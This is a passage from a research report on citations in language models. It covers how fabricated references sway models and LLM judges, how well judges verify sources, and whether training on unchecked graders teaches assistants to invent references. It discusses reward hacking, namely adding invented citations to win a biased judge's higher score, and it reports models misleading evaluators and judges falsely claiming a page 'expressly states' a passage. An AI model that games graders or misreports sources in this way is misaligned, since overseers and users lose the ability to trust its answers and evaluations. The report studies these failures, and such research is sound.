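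Citations increased trust, though random ones increased it less. Five citations did not increase trust more than one did. The statistical test treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, even though each person gave about ten of them, so the evidence is weaker than the published significance levels imply. But the direction of the effect agrees with the early finding by Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues that fake references swayed human judges.

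The LLM judges of 2026 reacted to irrelevant references in the opposite way, choosing answers less often when they contained them. This may be partly because the judges and the human participants saw different information. Ding and colleagues displayed each citation as a number in brackets, and the web address appeared only when the participant moved the mouse over it. Participants did this for 10% of the answers with citations, so for the other 90% they could not know that the source was irrelevant. An LLM judge reads the author, title or topic of an invented reference in the answer itself, so it can notice a poor fit without opening anything.

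Participants who checked a citation reported less trust in the answer. Seeing an irrelevant address may have lowered their trust, or people who already doubted the answer may have been more likely to check. Ding and colleagues favor the second explanation, but the experiment can't separate the two because participants chose what to check.

### True claims with false references

In AuthorityBench, Khurana and colleagues paired true and false claims with real and fabricated citations, in every combination. The full results show why the effect is not simple deference. The benchmark's 220,564 prompts use claims from four collections covering general knowledge, science, law and medicine, and each claim also appears without a citation. Three models responded to the full set and four others to a balanced sample of 15,000. Another model, Qwen3-8B, was given the correct answers and marked whether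 each response contained a false statement.

The table gives the share of wrong responses to true claims. The last column shows how a fabricated citation affected the error rate on false claims.

| Model | True claim, no citation | True claim, fabricated citation | Errors on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 44% | fell |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18% | 37% | fell |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 47% | fell |
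| Gemma 4 31B | 13% | 23% | rose |
| Phi-4 Mini | 36% | 41% | rose |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20% | 24% | rose |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% | 16% | no clear change |

Khurana and colleagues estimate that fabricated citations raised errors on true claims by 3 to 22 percentage points. They describe true claims with fabricated citations as the worst condition for every model, but in their data Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek V3.2 were wrong more often on false claims without any citation (42% and 19% of the time, respectively).

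They also attribute the errors to authority. If a model simply deferred to citations, adding one would reduce its errors on true claims and increase them on false claims. Llama, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude instead made more errors on true claims and fewer on false ones, which fits the suspicion described earlier.

A rough calculation for Claude supports this. Suppose that every wrong response to a true claim rejects it and every wrong response to a false claim accepts it. Without a citation, Claude then accepts 68% of true claims and 17% of false ones. With a fabricated citation, it accepts 53% and about 10%. The citation therefore reduces the odds of acceptance by a similar factor for true claims (1.9) and false ones (1.7). For Llama, the factors are 3.0 and 1.9.

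Phi-4 Mini and the two Gemma models made more errors on both true and false claims, which suspicion does not explain. The citation may have distracted them, or they may have invented details about the cited work. Under the single yes-or-no label, such a detail would count as an error even if the model judged the claim correctly.

Real citations on true claims also raised the error rate in six of the seven models. For GPT-5.4 mini, the increase was 15.6 points, compared with 19.6 for fabricated citations, so most of the effect did not depend on fabrication. But "real" here means only that the work exists. By design, half of the citations come from a different field than the claim, and all those on general-knowledge claims come from the other three fields. Many are therefore what this report calls unsupported citations. AuthorityBench does not measure how a model responds to a true claim with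 a source that supports it.

### Prestige, placement and the law

The prestige of the publication hardly mattered, although deference should also depend on who is being cited. Prestige changed no model's error rate by more than 3.7 points. The authors' surnames made little difference, and older citations were at most slightly more disruptive than recent ones.

The position of the citation mattered more. Error rates varied by 4 to 17 points across formats, depending on the model. Opening with "According to" and the source was one of the two riskiest formats for five of the seven models, while giving only an author and a year was the safest for six. This fits the earlier suggestion that a reference has a different effect before a claim than after a finished answer. No format was safe for every model. Footnotes, for example, reduced Gemma 3 4B's errors by 2.6 points but increased Phi-4 Mini's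 by 5.5.

Citations affected models' judgments of legal claims less than of other claims, often with no significant change. Khurana and colleagues suggest that the distinctive style of legal citations makes models demand better evidence, and note that error rates on legal claims were low to begin with. Averaging across citation types obscures a large difference for DeepSeek, which was wrong on 7% of legal claims with a legal citation but 36% of those with a citation from another field. Legal citations may have fitted the legal claims better because both came from the same collection.

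This robustness does not extend to deciding court cases. *AFL-Law* (2026) tested models on 100 cases from India's Supreme Court. A legally irrelevant expert cue favoring one side changed 37% of Grok 4-3's verdicts and 33% of Llama 4's. These are the highest rates the study highlights for authority cues, but with no rerun of the unaltered cases for comparison, an unknown share of the changes is noise.

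Differences between the tasks could explain the contrast. A citation in AuthorityBench accompanies a statement of law that is either right or wrong, while the cue in *AFL-Law* supports one party in a dispute. Many cases that reach a supreme court have reasonable arguments on both sides, so even a weak cue could change the verdict. The cue also resembles the one in Wang and colleagues' exam questions, where a Harvard professor told the judge which answer to choose.

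### Doubting a claim and marking down an answer

In AuthorityBench, models respond to a single claim, and the citation comes from the person asking. An LLM judge usually compares two answers, and the citation is part of what it has to assess. Suspicion of a citation can therefore be a mistake in AuthorityBench but reasonable in judging.

An invented source doesn't make a true claim false, so a model is wrong to reject the claim because of it. The invented source is still a fault in the answer, since it could mislead readers or waste their time. A judge can fairly mark an answer down for it when asked which answer is better overall, but should not when asked only which is correct, unless the reference is evidence that the writer made up other things too.

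## Do judges check the sources?

A judge can mark an answer down for an invented source only if it can detect that the source is invented. Most of the judges described so far had no search engine or copies of the cited works, so they had to rely on memory and on how plausible the references looked.

A full check of a reference answers three questions, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

- Does the work exist? A search of a library catalogue or the web can usually settle this.
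- Do the author, title and other details belong to the same work? This requires comparing each detail with the catalogue entry.
- Does the work support the claim? Someone has to read the relevant passage.

A reference can pass one check and fail another. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) describes references that combine one real paper's title with another's author list. Searches for the title and for the names both succeed, but no such paper exists, so Naboulsi counts the reference as fabricated. A reference that gives the wrong year for a real paper counts as real, because a reader can still find the paper. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) gives an example that fails only the check for whether the source supports the claim. A court filing cited a real case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, with the correct volume and page, but attributed to it a sentence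 that does not appear in the opinion.

### Memory and appearance

Even strong models are unreliable at checking from memory whether a source exists. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on legal questions without web access. Two LLM judges compared each free-text answer with an expert's and scored its correctness from 0 to 1. Among the short-answer tasks, the models did worst at naming the judge who decided a case (0.24) and at saying whether a given legal norm exists (0.28). They did best at explaining how two legal concepts differ (0.51). A model can therefore discuss a doctrine reasonably well even when it can't reliably identify whether a cited statute is real.

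Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested memory more directly in a pilot experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro saw 24 answers that each cited an internet standard that a newer one had already replaced. With only the citation to go on, it objected to all 24 answers, which would be a perfect score if only objections were counted, but it identified the replacement as the problem in only 11.

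The text of a reference also gives some evidence of whether it is real. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports on a small classifier that uses only this text. Given one real and one fabricated reference from a model it was not trained on, it would rank them correctly about 83% of the time. The main difference is that fabricated references list fewer authors. The classifier is useful for screening, but a writer could defeat it by adding names. It also can't help with the third check, whether the work supports the claim, because the text of a real reference is the same either way.

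In the same audit, the share of accurate references rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when three or more models agreed on a reference. Models are unlikely to invent the same title independently, so agreement is good evidence that a work exists. It is weaker evidence that a claim is true, because models often make the same mistakes. When Manrique and colleagues' models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Agreement is also of little use for checking obscure works, which few models remember.

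### A judge with web search

Naboulsi mainly studied whether training encourages models to fabricate citations, but the study also shows what an LLM judge can do when it can look up sources. Twelve open-weight models produced 40,840 citations in answers about US federal case law, science and medicine. Software that searched academic and legal databases confirmed 22% of them, classed 43% as fabricated and left the rest unresolved. An LLM judge then checked the 31,980 citations that the software had not confirmed, using up to three web searches for each.

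Before the main run, Naboulsi checked the method on 50 hand-labelled citations. The databases alone agreed with the labels on 46% of them, and the databases and judge together agreed on 96%. The judge clearly corrected many errors made by the databases, which do not cover every work. But 44 of the 50 citations were real, so a program that called everything real would have scored 88%, only four citations fewer than the combined method. The published significance test (p = 0.125) implies that the combined method classified every real work correctly and got four of the six fabrications right. Six fabrications are too few to show how well the method detects them.

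A second check used 150 citations from the main run, with fabrications deliberately oversampled. The combined method's accuracy, weighted to reflect the whole run, was 0.719, compared with 0.546 for labeling every citation real. The method caught 57 of the 73 fabrications, a recall of 0.781. Its precision, the share of its "fabricated" verdicts that were correct, was also 0.781.

Naboulsi concludes that the judge's typical mistake is to call a real work fabricated, which is true of the citations the judge decided. It called 60 fabricated and was wrong about 12. It restored 45 to "real" after the databases had failed to confirm them and was wrong about only 2. But the combined method's equal precision and recall imply that it made both kinds of error equally often, with 16 missed fabrications and 16 false accusations. Half of the missed fabrications were citations that the judge never examined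 because the databases had confirmed them.

Those database errors mostly concern the second check, whether the details belong together. A database can confirm that an identifier leads to a real paper even when the authors and title in the reference describe a different one. The sample of 150 included 20 citations that the databases had confirmed, and 8 of those were fabricated. Naboulsi then ran the judge on 6,852 other confirmed citations, and it labeled 27% of them fabricated. Some of those verdicts will also be false accusations.

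Precision also depends on how common fabrications are. Suppose a judge catches 78% of fabrications and wrongly accuses 10% of real references. If half the references are fabricated, 89% of its accusations are correct. If only 5% are fabricated, 29% are correct, because real references far outnumber fabricated ones. A judge that works well on a model that constantly fabricates references could therefore do more harm than good on one that rarely does.

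### Blocked pages and changing verdicts

A judge with web search can check only the sources it can open. In the second round, the judge left 188 of the 6,852 citations undecided. For at least 45 of these, the judge mentioned in its written reasoning a refused request, a cookie notice or a page that failed to load. It left 3.6% of medical citations undecided, compared with 2.1% of academic ones, probably because more medical journals restrict access.

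Legal citations had the opposite problem. The judge had no access to the case-law database that the software used, yet it called 57% of the legal citations it examined real, compared with 34% of academic and 27% of medical ones. It decided almost half of the legal citations after a single lookup, and nearly always called them real. One search may confirm that a case with that name exists, but not that the cited volume and page belong to it. Naboulsi warns that the judge may therefore have missed fabricated legal citations, but did not determine whether it had.

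The judge also changed during the run. Naboulsi divided the 31,980 judgments into three periods, based on how much checking the judge reported.

| Period | Citations | Real | Fabricated | Undecided | No checking reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 16,500 | 46% | 37% | 17% | 1.6% |
| Middle | 7,500 | 37% | 49% | 14% | 12.9% |
| Late | 7,980 | 43% | 50% | 7% | 1.1% |

The mix of citations was almost the same in each period, so the judge must have changed. Skipped checks do not explain the rise in "fabricated" verdicts. In the middle period, the judge labeled 54% of unchecked citations "real", a higher share than its average for that period. The verdicts also did not return to normal in the late period, even though checking had.

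In a smaller experiment, Naboulsi had the judge reconsider 500 citations from the first two periods, using identical prompts. Of the 421 it had originally called real or fabricated, it switched only 9 from one to the other. Of the 79 it had left undecided, it now called 43 fabricated. For unknown reasons, the judge seems to have become more willing to treat a failed search as proof that a work does not exist, although its instructions required positive evidence.

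The consistency rate described earlier would not reveal this kind of drift if the experimenter reran each judgment immediately. Drift distorts a comparison when it affects the compared groups differently. Naboulsi tested for this across the prompts used to elicit citations. A test based on the three periods found no significant difference (p = 0.12), but a test based on how much checking the judge reported found a significant one.

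Naboulsi assigned all the human labels without seeing the judge's verdicts, but without a second person's labels, nobody can tell how often two careful people would disagree. Such disagreement can be considerable. *L-MARS* (2025) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts on 65 legal claims with those of a human who could not see them. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), fell short of the 0.55 that the researchers had set in advance. It rose to 0.518 on the 35 claims for which neither the model nor the human had called the source unreachable, so some of the disagreement was about whether a page could be opened.

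### Does the source support the claim?

Naboulsi's judge did not attempt the third check because it was instructed to identify the work a citation referred to, not to decide whether that work supported the claim. A model that cited only real but irrelevant papers would have had a perfect record.

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave eight judges the text of the cited web page. They started from AI-written overviews of 25 topics and introduced errors into about 60% of the claims. For example, they changed one claim to describe the Taylor series as a finite sum, although the cited textbook defines it as an infinite one. For each of 624 claim-source pairs, the judges decided whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. Six LLMs proposed reference labels for these 1,248 decisions, and a human reviewed every label,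 including those for the 378 decisions on which the LLMs had disagreed.

The judges rejected about 86% of the subtlest alterations, such as crediting a discovery to the wrong person, and nearly all the outright reversals. But they also rejected many claims that the source supported, from 18% for GPT-5.4-mini to 47% for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. Those two judges had almost the same F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Readers can estimate the errors behind the F1 scores from the published rates.

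| Judge | F1 for support | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 | 21 of 115 | about 71 of 509 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.65 | 54 of 115 | about 12 of 509 |

Leung and colleagues conclude that excessive strictness is the main problem. Both judges did reject a larger share of the supported claims than they accepted of the unsupported ones. But GPT-5.4-mini made more false acceptances than false rejections in total, because the benchmark contained so many unsupported claims. In ordinary answers, where most citations may be sound, false rejections would probably outnumber false acceptances.

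More expensive judges were not consistently more accurate. On support, the eight judges' F1 scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, with overlapping margins of error. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.6, cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest. On relevance, the inexpensive GPT-5-mini did best, at 0.91, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worst, at 0.70. Part of that gap may come from the instructions, which tied relevance to whether a page provides "supporting information", so a judge could reasonably fail a page that was on the right topic but contradicted the claim.

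The benchmark also contains an incidental result about AI-written references. The cited page supported only 18% of all the claims, although Leung and colleagues had left about 40% of them unaltered, so more than half of the unaltered claims must also have lacked support. All the material comes from one long document, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere.

Differences in strictness also make it hard to say how common unsupported citations are. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) applied five verifiers to the same AI-written texts, and the highest estimate of the unsupported share was three to six times the lowest. Estimates can differ this much even when verifiers are similar in ability, because two verifiers can rank citations almost identically but use very different thresholds for support. On a set of 208 scientific claims, GPT-4o separated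 supported from unsupported claims no better than a model small enough to run locally.

### The right case and the wrong page

Verma tested a harder support check on legal citations, which often point to a particular page of a court opinion. The LLM judge read a passage with one citation marked, along with the text of the cited page, and decided whether the page supported the passage. Some of the citations were genuine, and Verma altered others by substituting a different case or changing only the page number.

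In Verma's study, fourteen configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google caught 93 to 100% of citations to an unrelated case. When the citation gave the right case but the wrong page, they caught only 37 to 61% in court opinions and 52 to 83% in legal briefs. Some of the altered pages may have supported the passage by chance, since three legal analysts agreed with the intended labels only 84 to 88% of the time. This disagreement is too small to explain most of the misses in court opinions.

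The judges often did not use the evidence they had. One passage quotes a rule that courts must analyze statements "in context" and cites page 364 of an opinion about Donald Trump's casino bonds. Verma changed the page number to 371, but page 371 describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the altered citation and supported its verdict with a sentence that is not on that page. In about two thirds of the missed errors that Verma examined, the judge gave a similar justification, claiming that the page "expressly states" something it does not.

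As with web pages, strictness explains part of the difference between judges. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages (61%) but also rejected 35% of genuine citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught the fewest (37%) and rejected only 4%. High reasoning effort improved both figures for GPT-5.4, which caught 60% of wrong pages instead of 49% and wrongly rejected 13% of genuine citations instead of 16%. This fits the earlier finding that reasoning protects a judge when it leads to the right answer, since the prompt contained everything needed to reach it.

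Verma also told the judges to look for the quoted words on the cited page. Every judge then caught more wrong pages but also rejected more genuine citations. Verma describes the judges as more skeptical overall but not more selective. Claude Opus 4.6 looks like an exception. On court opinions, its detection of wrong pages rose by 15 percentage points, while its false rejections rose by only 1 point.

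Real but misused sources can be far more common than invented ones. In the Colombian study, GPT-5.4, acting as judge, classified 5,140 legal norms cited by the 15 models. It rated 53.2% as correct, 45.2% as real norms that did not support the claim, and 1.6% as nonexistent. Checking only whether each norm existed would have caught about 1 in 29 of the bad citations.

A legal expert and two students tested the judge by checking the norms cited in a sample of answers. They agreed with it in 91% of cases about whether an answer contained a bad citation, and the judge never flagged an answer whose citations they had accepted. Manrique and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the answers it flags do contain bad citations. The disagreements were therefore all bad citations that the judge missed, so the true share of correct citations may be lower than 53.2%.

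The judge's memory could be part of the reason. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 15 models tested, and it rated 90.3% of its own citations correct, the highest share for any model. It may have been the best at citing Colombian law, since it also led the free-text ranking by a separate method. But a model that gets an article wrong when it writes an answer may make the same mistake when it judges one. The human team found that GPT-5.4 graded its own answers more harshly than they did. This is evidence against favoritism in the overall scores, but it doesn't test whether GPT-5.4 makes the same errors about particular norms when answering and judging.

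### When a record contradicts the documents

A developer can also give the judge a record to consult, such as a list of laws that are still in force. The judge can use it to catch a source that is real, correctly attributed and supportive of the claim, but out of date. In the main part of their study, Shah and colleagues tested what happens when such a record is incomplete.

Shah and colleagues used 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced, according to the standards' publisher. Each answer cited the old standard for a date after its replacement. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but the researchers had removed any sentence in the abstracts that stated the replacement. A judge got credit only if it gave the replacement as its reason for objecting.

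Each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations when given a correct line from the publisher's record. A simple lookup would have caught them all, so we learn little about the judges from this result. Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed the old document as "in force" for 24 standards. The table shows how many of those 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

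| Judge | Documents only | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the faulty record than with the documents alone, and this held when Shah and colleagues deleted a different random half of the replacements. One of the newer documents was titled "Reclassification of RFC 1142 to Historic", which strongly implies that the old standard, RFC 1142, is obsolete. Gemini still passed the answer that cited RFC 1142 when the record listed that standard as in force.

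Replacing the record's false "in force" line with a true one, "No replacement recorded", restored few of the lost catches. For three of the judges, the record's apparent standing mattered more. GPT-5.5 kept only 9 of its 24 catches when the "in force" line was headed as an official lookup, but kept all 24 when the same line was headed as an "unverified note from an automated tagger". The heading is an authority cue attached to the judge's own evidence instead of to the answer, and it had a larger effect than most of the labels described earlier.

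The judges had some reason to trust the record, since nothing in the prompt suggested that it had gaps. But they can be faulted for raising no objection to 75 of the 77 outdated citations they missed with the "in force" record. Shah and colleagues wondered whether the judges stayed silent because the reply format offered no way to report a conflict between the record and the documents. When the researchers added one, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 citations, but the other judges rarely or never did.

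The warning that the record was incomplete led the judges to call some valid citations outdated. Shah and colleagues included 48 answers citing a standard that a newer document had amended but not replaced, so the citation was still valid. GPT-5.5 wrongly called 8 of these outdated when it had only the documents, 0 when it also had the record, which was correct about them, and 8 again when the warning was added. Gemini went from 6 to 0 and back to 6. The judges seem to have switched from trusting the record to trusting the documents, without weighing one against the other.

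Whether a judge is better off with an imperfect record depends on how much is missing. If a judge catches every replacement in the record and a share g of those missing from it, and a share m is missing, it catches

(1 − m) + m × g

of all outdated citations. GPT-5.5 caught 96% from the documents alone, and its g was 9/24. The record therefore helps it catch more only if fewer than about 7% of replacements are missing. The threshold is about 11% for Gemini and roughly a third for Claude and Gemma, which caught fewer from the documents. These thresholds assume that entries go missing at random, whereas a real record is more likely to lack the most recent changes. They also rest on only 24 deletions, and the choice of deletions matters. In the pilot, which deleted a different set, Claude kept 10 of the 11 catches it had made from the documents.

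## Does rewarding unchecked references teach assistants to invent them?

Language models still invent many of the references they give. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* collected 69,557 scholarly references in four fields from ten commercial models and used software to look them up in three databases. The share with no match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates somewhat overstate how many references were invented, since a web search found that 8 out of 75 unmatched references were real. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5-mini's rate was a quarter of GPT-4o-mini's, but Claude Haiku 4.5's was higher than Haiku 3.5's (48.8%).

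Some invented references end up in published work. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. Some real references go unmatched because databases miss works and software misreads titles, so the researchers estimated inventions from how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before LLMs came into wide use. By August 2025 the excess was 0.2 to 0.4% of references in three of the four collections, and 1.9% in SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law. Projecting to the end of the year, they estimated that 2025 papers would contain 146,932 invented references.

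Subtracting the earlier level is important because errors in reading references from PDF files can look just like invented references. After a re-audit found this problem, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdrew its estimate that 17% of the references in AI survey papers could not be resolved.

### Four explanations

The simplest explanation for invented references is that a model has not retained a suitable source and produces something that looks like one. If so, larger models or better search should fix the problem. Naboulsi objects that commercial legal research tools, which search a case-law database before answering, still hallucinated 17 to 33% of the time in an earlier study. But search can return the wrong case, so this result does not rule out missing knowledge.

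A second explanation is that training rewards guessing. As Naboulsi recounts, Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that standard training and tests favor a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model with probability p of being right gains by guessing if

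p > c / (1 + c).

If wrong answers lose no points (c = 0), the model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right. If they lose 3 points, it should guess only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Another possibility is that a model trained to follow instructions supplies references because the user asked for them, even when it can't recall any.

Reward hacking differs from all of these because it depends on a grader who doesn't check. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an LLM judge's score as

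score = true quality + bias + noise.

If a biased judge gives higher scores to answers with references, a model can raise its score by adding them. When grading rewards guessing but checks the answers, an invented reference counts as wrong and earns nothing, so the model still does better with a real one. When nobody checks, real and invented references earn the same bonus, so inventing one raises the model's score even if it has no chance of naming a real one.

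Judges can also penalize references, as the 2026 judges did with the crude ones in CALM's tests. Training on their verdicts would presumably discourage references of that kind. Some training rewards do check sources. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) trains models to write peer reviews and rebuttals, and imposes a penalty of 1.0 if any reference doesn't match a paper the model retrieved.

Naboulsi's closest precedent for models learning to exploit graders is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), in which Wen and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback learned to mislead their human evaluators, although nobody had trained them to do so. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, raises a similar problem for models trained on their own verdicts, which do not reliably track correctness when the model has no reference answer to compare with.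 Developers now look for fabricated citations as a sign that an answer is exploiting an LLM judge, and *PReMISE* (2026) puts them first in its list of such signs. None of this shows that rewards cause models to invent references.

### Following models through training

Naboulsi tried to separate the explanations by comparing models at successive stages of training, and registered the hypotheses and analyses before querying any model. The 900 questions cover US federal case law, science and medicine. In each subject, 100 questions concern well-known works, 100 concern real works cited only 2 to 49 times, and 100 concern works that do not exist, so any citation given in reply is invented.

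The twelve models form three series, two built on Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and one on OLMo 2 (13 billion). Each series starts with a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers, and preference optimization trains it on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The last model in each series is the finished release, which in the Llama series has also had reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

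Every model answered every question under four prompts, for a total of 43,200 answers:

- the question alone
- the question with a request for at least two academic citations
- the question with a note that admitting uncertainty is better than giving a wrong citation
- the question with a request for at least three detailed paragraphs, with no mention of sources.

An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one invented citation. Answers without citations counted as honest. The citation checker made errors in both directions (see the previous section), so the differences between models are more reliable than the rates.

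On the obscure works, the estimated share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the finished models. The table gives the raw figures for all questions and prompts combined. The last row for each series is calculated from the published rates.

| Series | Share of answers | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | With any citation | 21% | 62% | 80% | 80% |
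| | With an invented citation | 9% | 36% | 51% | 53% |
| | Invented, among those with any | 44% | 57% | 63% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | With any citation | 19% | 67% | 84% | 84% |
| | With an invented citation | 9% | 29% | 41% | 41% |
| | Invented, among those with any | 48% | 42% | 48% | 48% |
| OLMo 2 13B | With any citation | 5% | 55% | 76% | 76% |
| | With an invented citation | 3% | 34% | 49% | 49% |
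| | Invented, among those with any | 62% | 62% | 64% | 63% |

On average, 63% of the rise in fabricated answers came with supervised fine-tuning and 36% with preference optimization. The final stage added almost nothing.

Reward hacking does not easily explain this timing, because supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate examples and gives it no reward to hack. Preference training can directly account for only about a third of the rise in these models. Preferences could also have had an indirect influence if the people who wrote or selected the examples favored answers with sources, but Naboulsi's design cannot test that.

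The rate stopped rising when the Llama models moved to checkable rewards, which is consistent with unchecked rewards having caused the rise. This is weak evidence, because the models were already citing something in at least 80% of their answers, so the rate had limited room to rise further.

The table also suggests that most of these models learned to cite more often, but not to invent more often when they cited. In the 70B and OLMo series, the share of citing answers that contained an invention was about the same at the end of training as at the start, so inventions became more common because citations did. In the 8B series, that share rose from 44% to 65%, but its citing answers also came to contain more citations (1.8 on average, up from 1.2), which gave each answer more chances to include an invented one. The comparison is rough because the base models rarely cited anything. The OLMo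 base model did so in only about 190 of 3,600 answers, and those may not be typical.

Rewarding references without checking them would teach an assistant to cite sources regardless of what it knows. Training it to imitate example answers full of references could teach the same habit.

### The prediction that failed

The obscure works were supposed to separate reward hacking from missing knowledge. A model that can't recall an obscure work is in much the same position as one asked about a work that doesn't exist, so if only knowledge mattered, it should behave similarly in both cases. Naboulsi expected reward to make the two cases differ, since a correct citation exists only for the obscure work. The registered prediction was that fabrication would rise most steeply over training for obscure works.

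The odds of fabrication roughly doubled with each stage, and they rose about as fast for obscure works as for well-known ones. The factor was 1.09 times as large for obscure works, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.98 to 1.21. The odds rose more slowly for nonexistent works, perhaps because fabrication was already common for them at the start.

Naboulsi also ran only twelve of the 23 open-weight models registered for the study, which left a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. After seeing the null result, Naboulsi added three more of the registered models, under a rule that fixed which ones to add and forbade adding others later. This raised the chance to 83%, and the ratio for obscure works fell to 0.93 (0.86 to 1.01), slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction.

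The failure is weaker evidence against the reward-hacking explanation than it might seem. A grader who never looks up sources cannot tell an obscure work from an invented one, and so would reward a citation equally on all three kinds of question. The simplest version of reward hacking therefore predicts a broad rise, which is what happened. Naboulsi also cites a 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues trained a model in environments with exploitable rewards, and its misbehavior spread far beyond them. But the obedience explanation also predicts a broad rise, so the stages of training don't favor either explanation.

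Missing knowledge clearly plays a part. When prompted with only the question, the models (base and post-trained together) fabricated in 16% of answers about well-known works, 29% about obscure ones and 55% about nonexistent ones. But missing knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, because these rates fell to 11%, 8% and 14% when the prompt included the note that uncertainty was acceptable, which added no information about the works.

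### Asking for citations

Naboulsi's clearest result comes from changing only the prompt. Asking for citations raised the estimated fabrication rate of post-trained models (those at any stage after the base) from 34.2% with the bare question to 73.7%. In base models, it lowered the rate from 9.0% to 0.8%. The rate fell because these models mostly stopped citing anything, since they had not been trained to follow such requests.

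A request for citations may also lead to a longer answer, with more room for fabrication. The prompt that asked for three detailed paragraphs controlled for this. Post-trained models fabricated in 45% of those answers, 28 percentage points less than when the prompt asked for citations. The gap was only 13 points under the registered procedure, which relied on the databases alone to confirm that a reference was real. Even that gap is much larger than chance would explain, so length is not the main reason that requests for citations increase fabrication.

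The number of citations matters more. The prompt asked for at least two, and one invention is enough for an answer to count as fabricated. If each citation has an independent chance f of being invented, the chance that an answer with k citations contains an invention is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If each citation independently has a probability f = 0.4 of being invented, the chance that a response contains at least one invented citation is 40% with one citation, 64% with two and 78% with three. A model could therefore look much less honest when asked for sources without inventing a larger share of them. Naboulsi's data partly support this. Across fifteen models, the request multiplied the odds of fabrication 6.75 times as much in post-trained models as in base ones. With the number of citations held constant, this ratio was 2.28. The adjustment is imperfect because the request increases the number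 of citations, but it suggests that much of the effect comes from citing more.

For well-known works, base and post-trained models together fabricated citations in 16% of answers to the bare question, 14% of long answers and 45% of answers to prompts that requested citations. One possible explanation is that when a question is about one famous paper, a model can name it correctly and still need a second source to satisfy the request. The added source may often be the invented one, though Naboulsi does not report which citation in an answer was false.

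*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* is further evidence that asking for citations affects whether models give them. Its ten models gave no formal citations in 3,030 answers to prompts that didn't ask for any. Naboulsi's models gave citations in 68% of their answers to the bare question, probably because the questions were about particular publications, which invited citations. The software used in *How LLMs Cite* also applied a stricter definition of a citation when the prompt hadn't asked for one.

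This evidence fits obedience well, but it doesn't rule out reward hacking. Graders have most reason to reward references when the user has asked for them, so a model trained on their verdicts could learn to produce references mainly on request. Naboulsi acknowledges that controlling for length doesn't help separate the two explanations.

### A base model that behaved like an assistant

The three added models were an instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, one of them a base model. Adding them hardly changed the result for post-trained models, whose average fabrication rate rose from 35.2% to 74.9% when the prompt asked for citations. It did change the result for base models, whose average fell only from 11.9% to 10.1% because the Qwen base model's rate rose while the other three fell.

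| Base model | Question alone | Citations requested |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47.8% | 71.7% |

Naboulsi does not know why. One possibility is that Qwen's original training text included many instructions with answers, so the model learned to comply with requests before any post-training. If so, a model can acquire the whole habit without a grader ever rewarding it for a reference, though such rewards could still affect other models. This point rests on a single model and on its developer's description of it as a base model.

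All fifteen models have open weights and at most 72 billion parameters. Naboulsi had planned to test closed commercial models at this stage but did not, so the results may not apply to the strongest assistants of 2026, especially those that search the web before answering.

### Traces inside the model

If a model's internal activations distinguished real references from invented ones, the model would have usable information that its answers did not reflect, and missing knowledge would be a less convincing explanation for the invented references. Naboulsi looked for this distinction in the finished 8B model with a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input.

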